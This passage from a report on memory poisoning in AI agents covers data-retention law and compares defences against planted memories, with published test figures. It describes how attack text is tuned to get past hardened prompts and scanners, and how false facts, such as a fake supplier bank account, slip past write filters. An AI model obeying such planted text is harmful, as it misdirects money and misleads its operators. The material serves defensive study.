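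The last two rows matter most for a stateful agent. Data with a 30-day limit is deleted automatically, whereas a conversation object stays until someone deletes it, as do session transcripts in Claude Managed Agents. AWS's AgentCore Memory lets developers set raw events to expire after at most 365 days, but a company that relies on this still has to find out what happens to the memories extracted from those events.

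Zero Data Retention is almost by definition incompatible with hosted memory, since a provider can't store an agent's history without retaining data. Customers who need Zero Data Retention have to use a stateless API and hold the state themselves. OpenAI's encrypted reasoning items are a partial workaround.

Consumer products also require users to delete different kinds of state separately. Ding and colleagues note from OpenAI's documentation that in ChatGPT these include saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps. Deleting a chat that mentions an illness may leave the saved memory of it in place. The public controls they reviewed for several assistants generally let people view or delete memories but rarely showed what else the service had derived from them.

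### The law on erasing and on keeping

If Maria lives in the European Union, Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives her a right to have her personal data erased "without undue delay". This right applies, for instance, when the company no longer needs the data or when she withdraws the consent that allowed its use. The company normally has a month to act. The duty falls on the company that decides how to use the data, and its cloud provider must help it comply.

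The right covers personal data in any form, including a summary or embedding that still relates to Maria as well as the message she typed. Backups make deletion harder in practice. The UK's regulator, which applies a nearly identical law, accepts that data may remain in a backup until the company overwrites it on schedule, provided that nobody uses it before then. Restoring the data to an agent's memory would break that condition.

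One exception in Article 17 lets a company keep data that it needs for legal claims. The manufacturer could rely on this exception to keep the fraudulent email even if the email named a real person. Courts can also order a company to keep data that it would otherwise delete.

On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete, including those that users had asked it to delete and those that privacy law might require it to delete. The order came in a copyright case that The New York Times had brought against OpenAI in December 2023. The news organisations in the case argued that deleted chats might contain evidence of ChatGPT reproducing their articles. The order affected ordinary ChatGPT accounts and API customers without Zero Data Retention. District Judge Sidney Stein rejected OpenAI's privacy objection in June.

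The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, under an agreement that the court approved in October, and OpenAI returned to its usual deletion periods. It still had to preserve the logs it had already set aside and keep saving chats from accounts that the news organisations had flagged. While the duty lasted, for more than four months, deleting a conversation removed it from the user's screen but did not affect whether OpenAI kept it.

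The order didn't affect customers with Zero Data Retention, because OpenAI had no stored content of theirs to preserve. A company whose agent runs in a stateful runtime lacks that protection, so a similar order could cover its transcripts. Whether the company could keep its promise to erase Maria's data would then depend on a lawsuit that involved neither of them.

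## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

The finance manager had to find every copy of the false account number, and the six payments had already left the bank. A defence could have acted earlier, either when the agent read the January email, when the memory writer saved the claim, when a later session retrieved it, or when the agent paid. In published tests, defences at the reading and saving steps stop most planted commands but far fewer plain false statements. A check on the payment itself can stop both, if somebody has decided in advance which payments need one.

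### Telling the model what not to save

The cheapest defence is to tell the model not to save what it reads in documents. Pulipaka and colleagues tried four versions of this against the attack text that had planted false memories in six models:

- Simple hardening adds a short warning to the end of the system prompt. It tells the model to treat outside content as untrusted and to save nothing from it unless the user directly confirms.
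- Optimised hardening uses a longer instruction that a program called GEPA refined automatically. In each round, a language model studied the cases in which the current instruction had failed and proposed a revision.
- Marking encloses the document between lines that label it untrusted and adds a reminder after it.
- The combined defence uses simple hardening and marking together.

The researchers then repeated their search for an attack text with access to the defended prompt and produced an adaptive version. Each table cell shows the write rate for the original text, then for the adaptive one, over 500 false memories about the user.

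| Model | No defence | Simple hardening | Optimised hardening | Marking | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4% | 96.8% → 93.2% | 0% → 2.6% | 69.6% → 84.0% | 16.0% → 26.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8% | 94.6% → 90.4% | 1.2% → 15.2% | 4.6% → 4.8% | 1.8% → 2.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2% | 21.0% → 6.6% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0.2% |
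| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0% | 86.6% → 98.8% | 6.2% → 64.6% | 4.8% → 3.2% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2% | 89.4% → 96.6% | 0.4% → 25.2% | 78.8% → 67.4% | 68.2% → 56.4% |

The same short warning cut Gemini's write rate from 88.6% to zero but left GPT-5.5's at 94.6%. Customers can therefore judge such a warning only by testing it on the model they use.

Optimised hardening worked well against the original attack but much less well against adaptive text. With hardening, the attack success rate on Kimi K2.6 fell to 6.2%, but the adaptive text raised it to 64.6%. On DeepSeek, the rate rose from 0.4% to 25.2%. The paper's running text gives 21.8% instead of 25.2%, but both of its tables give 25.2%, so the tables are the better guide. The difference hardly matters because it is within the margin of 3.8 points either way.

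Something similar had happened during the instruction's development. An early version handled 22 of 24 validation cases correctly, but only 6 of 24 when the researchers switched to a stronger attack and a new set of cases. It took another round of optimisation to handle all 24. The final instruction describes the typical form of the attack it was trained on, which probably helps explain both its success and its fragility.

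Under optimised hardening, the adaptive text raised Kimi's write rate for memories that would lead an agent to do harm from 2.5% to 37.5%. If retrieval and use stayed at the rates in the undefended tests (95% and 82%), about 29% of such attacks would succeed from start to finish, compared with about 2% with the original text and 63% with no defence.

No single version was best for every model. Choosing the best version for each model would have kept the write rate at 3.4% or less for five of the six, but that requires seeing the results first. The adaptive text wasn't the strongest possible attack, since it did worse than the original in several cells. A real attacker would keep whichever text worked better and continue searching.

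The hardened models still usually saved what users asked them to save. Under each kind of hardening, Pulipaka and colleagues gave each of the six models 70 direct requests to remember something. The models called the memory tool in 839 of 840 cases, and what they saved matched the request in 95%. The requests came without documents, so the test could not measure the drawbacks of marking.

The larger drawback is for agents that are supposed to learn from incoming mail without being asked. Under the optimised instruction, the manufacturer's agent would not have saved the false account number, but it would not save a genuine change of delivery address either. The instruction also tells the model to follow whatever the user has typed, so it does not block attacks like the "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft investigated, which put the request in the user's own message box.

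### Scanners and probes

A second model can also scan each document before the agent reads it. Pulipaka and colleagues tested five open-weight models as scanners on 900 documents, inserting one hostile passage at a random point in each. The scanner had to detect any hostile passage and identify where it began and ended, so that software could remove it and pass on the rest. The best scanner, Gemma-4-26B, detected almost every passage and located about 97% of them, although the test accepted rough matches for the boundaries. The smallest detected about 70% to 85% and located fewer than half. None of the five flagged a clean document.

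These figures are probably the best case. The hostile passages came from 20 fixed templates, most of them recognisable as instructions, and nobody rewrote them to get past the scanner. Torres and colleagues tested two existing detectors on emails they wrote in two styles, one that gave orders and one that stated false facts or made polite requests. DataFilter, a model trained to find injected instructions, caught none of the emails. PromptArmor, which asks a general model to look for injections, caught 85% of the first style and 6% of the second, which is the style of the supplier's email about its new bank account.

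Some filters, such as perplexity filters, check the form of the text instead of its meaning. A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability, so it can catch the odd strings that automatic optimisation tends to produce. Wang and colleagues report in *MemPoison* that neither such a filter nor paraphrasing the input stopped their attack, which embeds its trigger in a sentence that reads like an ordinary fact.

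A provider can also detect poisoned documents with an activation probe, a small classifier trained on the numbers a model computes while processing a document. Pulipaka and colleagues trained probes for six open-weight models using 125 clean documents and 250 poisoned ones. The best single-layer probe for each model reached an AUROC between 0.93 and 0.99. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned document scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

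A detector with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If an agent again reads 20,000 emails a year and two of them are attacks, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of clean mail would raise about 200 false alarms to catch those two. The probes also worked on GPT-OSS-20B, which stored none of the planted memories in a smaller test, so they may detect the presence of a hostile passage rather than whether the model is about to obey it. A probe has to be fitted to each model. A simple method of transferring one between models gave results close to guessing, although a better method recovered an AUROC of 0.74 to 0.85.

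### A policy for what enters memory

A service can control the memory store instead of restricting what the agent reads. Where a separate model writes the memories, the choice of that model makes a large difference. Pulipaka and colleagues had five small models extract memories from the same 420 conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 stored the planted memory in 24% of cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in 64%. The models received only the user's question and the agent's answer, not the document, so an attack had to affect the answer first. The cautious models often stored nothing in doubtful cases. The comparison counted only planted memories, so it doesn't show how many genuine ones these models would have skipped.

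Torres and colleagues built a stricter gate, AM-Sentry, for assistants that turn nearly every incoming message into a memory. A language model scores each candidate memory, and ordinary code turns the scores into a decision. The policy has three strengths. The mildest only asks the model whether the memory will be useful. In the middle one, the model gives scores between 0 and 1 for origin (o), reliability (r), type (t) and usefulness (u), and the code computes

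U = 0.6u + 0.4r

V = t × (1 − o)

The defence admits a memory if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. Type is 1 for an instruction, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a plain fact. Origin is 1 for the user, 0.5 for a client's email and 0.2 for an untrusted sender.

An instruction from an untrusted sender gets V = 1 × 0.8 = 0.8, so the code rejects it. The same instruction from a client's address gets V = 0.5 and passes if it seems useful. Under the paper's scoring guide, the false bank details could count as contact information from an untrusted sender, essential but unreliable. Then V = 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08 and U = 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6, and the code admits them. The formula guards against commands from strangers but can admit false information like the bank details that caused the manufacturer's loss.

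The strictest policy uses a seven-item checklist and rejects outright any candidate that scores low on the item about harmful changes to the agent's behaviour. A second model then looks for signs that the candidate has manipulated the first. This policy could stop the false bank details, but it might stop genuine ones for the same reason.

Results against the polite emails, which were harder to detect, followed the same order. Without a defence, the assistants stored about 98% of the planted items. The mildest policy still admitted 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 97% with GPT-5.4-mini, and the middle one admitted at least 70% with GPT-5.4-mini and with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The strictest admitted 15% on average with those three models but 77% with the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, which struggled with the checklist. AM-Sentry can also screen retrieved memories before the agent reads them. With the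 strictest policy and the screen, under 12% of attacks succeeded with the three larger models and about 20% with Llama, compared with about 60% without a defence.

Torres and colleagues measured the defences' effect on performance in a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, some of which changed earlier ones. For A-Mem, one of the five agent designs, the strictest policy or the screen lowered the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 of how closely answers match a reference, by 0.01 to 0.04 with most models. Neither made it harder to choose the right tool. Llama blocked so many legitimate memories that its scores fell further. ExpeL, an agent that learns from its own past attempts, also performed worse as the policy grew stricter.

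A real year of work contains more unusual but legitimate changes than the 32 events in the test, so the defence may interfere with legitimate work more than the test showed. The strictest policy also needs two model calls for every memory it lets through, and the test did not measure delay or price. The weights in the formulas were chosen by intuition. The attackers did not know about the defence, and one who did could word an instruction as contact information.

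### Records that are harmless alone

Gao and colleagues found that checks on single records miss those that do harm only in combination. One of these records can be genuine. Suppose the manufacturer's agent has stored a real company rule that invoices from trusted suppliers need no second approval. An email then leads the agent to store the statement that a new firm is a trusted supplier. Together, the two records exempt an attacker's invoices from second approval.

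A filter that checks records as they are written can't easily catch harm that comes from a combination of records. The second record may not exist when the first arrives, and when it does arrive, the filter would have to compare it with everything already in the store. A store of 1,000 records contains 499,500 pairs and about 166 million sets of three. Which of those sets can do harm also depends on future requests.

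Checking records for conflicts takes much less work after retrieval, because ten retrieved records make only 45 pairs. Lin and colleagues describe MemGov, which checks the retrieved records against rules about which records are eligible for the request and which pairs are incompatible. It returns either a compatible set or a record of the conflict. Someone has to write the rules, and rules about pairs can miss a conflict that arises only when three records are combined.

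A-MemGuard needs no such rules. It draws a separate chain of reasoning from each related memory and treats disagreement as a sign of poisoning. Torres and colleagues object that this doesn't work for memories that store facts, because a bank account number contains no reasoning to compare. The method would also have worked poorly in the manufacturer's June session, because the planted note and the records of later payments all pointed to the same wrong account.

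### Confirmation, source labels and expiry

A person asked to approve each memory write can check it first, for example by phoning the supplier. How well this works depends on what the person approves. In Rehberger's attack on Gemini, an ordinary "yes" gave permission to save false facts because the user did not know what the reply would authorise. PerMIT, described by Lin and colleagues, asks for confirmation of an exact value for a particular tool, such as an account number for payments, and does not accept a general "yes". PerMIT's machine-checked proof covers actions for a single user, but extending it to community endorsements requires further assumptions.

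Asking users to confirm each memory write takes up their attention. An assistant that turned 20,000 emails a year into memories would ask for about 80 confirmations every working day, and the user would soon approve them without reading. Confirmation suits rare writes with serious consequences, such as changes to payment details and permissions. VerificAgent goes further by having people audit the candidate memories before freezing them, so the agent stops learning until somebody repeats the audit.

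Source labels ask less of people. If a record carries the identity of whoever made the claim, later software can decide what the claim may be used for. The rule that matters most is that stored text never gains more authority than its source. For a record m drawn from sources s_1 to s_n, one simple form of it is

authority(m) ≤ min(authority(s_1), ..., authority(s_n))

unless somebody with enough authority explicitly endorses m. Lin and colleagues describe a system called TMA-NM that ties authority to verified origins and explicit endorsement in this spirit. It targets three ways in which text can seem to gain authority. A summary may drop the word "claims", a trusted tool may repeat what a stranger wrote, or several planted copies may look like independent confirmation. TMA-NM's designer, Louck, checked the rule in a limited formal model and supplemented this with a mathematical argument.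 The guarantee holds only if the software labels the origins correctly in the first place.

The best evidence that labels help comes from Zhan and colleagues' study of authority collapse. Separate labels worked far better than naming the source in the memory's text, and they did not reduce the number of tasks completed. This suggests that software should enforce the labels rather than leave the model to weigh them. The tests covered claims from honest sources, not planted claims designed to obtain a better label.

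Labels become less practical when a memory has many sources. If 1% of messages are untrusted and each memory draws on four messages, about 4% of memories will have at least one untrusted source. If each memory summarises 100 messages, the share is 63%, and a strict rule would bar most of the store from influencing any important action. The LinEra experiment showed the same problem with deletion by lineage. In both cases, the remedy is to write memories from small pieces of text.

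A milder use of labels is to rank untrusted sources lower in the search. In *Utility Under Attack*, Lin and colleagues report that plain false statements got past content screening, and that a stronger penalty for untrusted sources restored accuracy but could also push out genuine evidence from them.

Expiry limits the damage but does not prevent it. In the invoice example, the illustrative rates gave an average of 2.2 misdirected payments after January, or £8,800. If unconfirmed memories expired after 90 days, the note could affect only about three later payments, and the average would fall to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.6, or £2,400. But each successful payment may create a new record with a new date, so the 90 days must be counted from the original source, which again requires provenance. A rule that keeps records for as long as the agent uses them would preserve a successful planted record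 and discard genuine ones that come up rarely. The 90-day limit would also remove harmless preferences, so Maria would have to say again that she prefers email.

### Checks at the action

All these defences leave some false records in the store, so what the agent can do with them matters more than any single filter. CaMeL, first published in 2025, and the similar systems FIDES and PCAS track where each piece of data came from. Lin and colleagues summarise the approach as separating control from data. The user's request determines which steps the agent takes, and untrusted text can supply values for those steps but can't add or change steps. A policy sets which values each tool may receive. If the agent reads an account number in an email, the number keeps its "untrusted email" label, and the policy can block it from the payment tool however convincing the email was.

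This protection works within a run but may not last beyond it. Lin and colleagues count CaMeL among the defences that mostly operate within one session, and in *Ghost in the Agent*, FIDES lost its labels between sessions. Extending the approach across sessions means storing the labels with each memory and keeping them through every summary and merge. That is difficult because the memory writer is usually a language model that rewrites text without recording where each part came from.

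Two of the systems that Lin and colleagues describe do part of this tracking. TMA-NM applies its rule about authority both when a service stores a record and when an agent acts on it. MemLineage signs records of where memories came from and how the service derived them, and checks those records before a sensitive action. Its guarantee depends on the system giving the important links enough weight, because it ignores links below a certain threshold. An attacker would therefore want a planted sentence to influence a summary only slightly in each of several steps. Neither system is evidence that a hosted runtime offers such tracking today.

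Some decisions depend on whether a check has already taken place. An agent that reads "this payee has passed verification" in its own memory may skip the verification. Proof-of-Execution Memory has the agent consult a receipt that trusted software wrote when the check ran, instead of a memory entry that an attacker could have planted. If every important step produces a receipt, this would stop the false precedents in MPBench, which describe successful tasks that never happened.

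The manufacturer could have used a much simpler defence. Its payment tool could accept only account numbers from the supplier file, and a person could phone the supplier before changing the file. The agent's memory would then not affect where the money goes. The phone check adds one call whenever a supplier really changes its bank. This defence would also have stopped the January payment, which no defence of the memory store would have prevented.

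That works because the company knows exactly what a correct payment looks like. A planted preference for an expensive supplier would pass the same check, since paying a listed supplier is legitimate. For such choices, the company has to rely on source labels or on people who review the results.

### Verifiable Memory Governance

A customer choosing between services needs to know which of these controls are in place and whether they work. Lin and colleagues, most of whom work for the memory company MemTensor, combine the conditions discussed in earlier sections into Verifiable Memory Governance, a framework with five requirements.

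| Requirement | What must hold | What would have happened to the false bank details |
|---|---|---|
| Write authorisation | Every record has an authenticated source with permission to write it | The email's sender fails authentication, or the record names the sender |
| Provenance visibility | An authorised auditor can trace every version of a record to its original writes | The finance manager finds the January email in minutes |
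| Principal-scoped retrieval | A search returns only records that the person or agent asking may see now | Agents without access to supplier records never receive the note |
| Rollbackability | The service can restore an earlier state with today's deletions and access rules applied | The company restores December's memory without bringing back erased data |
| Verified forgetting | After a deletion, test questions expose the content with a probability of at most ε, fixed in advance | Tests show whether a summary still contains the account number |

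The first requirement in symbols is that for every record m in the store,

src(m) ≠ ⊥ and auth_W(src(m), m, t_w(m)) = 1

where src(m) is the source, ⊥ means that the source is missing, and auth_W returns 1 if the policy in force at the time of writing, t_w(m), permitted that source to write that record. The service must evaluate this itself. A note in the record saying that the finance department approved it doesn't count.

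A service passes only if all five requirements hold at the same time. It could nearly manage that by storing nothing, since an empty store contains no unauthorised records and leaks none. Lin and colleagues therefore add a condition on usefulness. Let U_D be the agent's score on a set of legitimate tasks D that depend on memory, and U_D^∅ its score with memory switched off. Then

U_D ≥ u_min > U_D^∅

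where u_min is a minimum that the tester sets beforehand. The agent has to do better than it would without memory, by enough to meet the chosen standard. This rules out a memory writer that is safe only because it refuses everything. Acceptance of legitimate writes and success on permitted reads need separate scores, so a high result on one can't hide a failure on the other.

Provenance visibility can conflict with verified forgetting, just as immutable logs can conflict with erasure requests. The framework adopts a similar compromise, in which the service may keep the links between records after deleting the text they point to.

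A test's result depends on the boundary the tester declares. If a provider leaves its logs or backups outside that boundary, the test doesn't cover them, so a customer should ask what the boundary is before asking for the score. Lin and colleagues present a specification, so a claim about a deployed service would need a separate evaluation of how its memory, tools and users work together.

### What the provider can do and what the customer can do

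A company with its own database could apply every defence in this section except, in most cases, the probes. With a hosted runtime, the company and the provider divide the work.

| Defence | Provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings and marking | In the built-in prompts and around content that its tools fetch | In its own instructions and around documents it sends |
| Scanning documents | Everything the agent reads | Only content that passes through the customer's systems first |
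| Activation probes | On models whose internal numbers it can read | Only on open-weight models that it runs itself |
| Choice of memory writer | Sets the default | Where the service allows another model or prompt |
| Policy on writes | At the store, for every write | Only if the service lets the customer's code approve writes |
| Source labels | Records them at the write and keeps them through merges | Supplies the verified login and checks labels before its tools act |
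| Expiry, versions and snapshots | Builds them | Chooses periods, and decides what to restore |
| Separation of users | Keeps companies apart | Keeps its own users apart |
| Checks on actions | For tools it operates, such as a gateway | For its own tools, under any runtime |

The provider has the most influence over what enters memory because it controls the built-in prompts, the memory tool and the way documents appear to the model. Pulipaka and colleagues found that write rates depend heavily on this set-up, most of which a customer of a hosted service usually can't change. The customer has more influence over actions because it owns the payment system, knows which payments are legitimate and is the only party that can confirm whether a supplier has really changed accounts.

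Providers don't always accept their share of responsibility under this division, as OpenAI's reply to Rehberger and Anthropic's reply to Cisco showed. Customers therefore can't assume that a provider will treat a poisoned memory as a fault in its service.

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance, lists memory poisoning among the main risks for agents under the code ASI06. Lin and colleagues treat Gudur and Rajkumar's OWASP Agent Memory Guard, an open-source program released in August 2026, as an industry reference and report that it offers integrity checks, policy enforcement, snapshots and rollback. A company that runs its own memory store can put such a program between the agent and the store. In a hosted runtime, the provider would have to install it or let the customer's code handle each read and write. Otherwise, the customer can apply these four measures only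 to copies of the store that the service lets it export.
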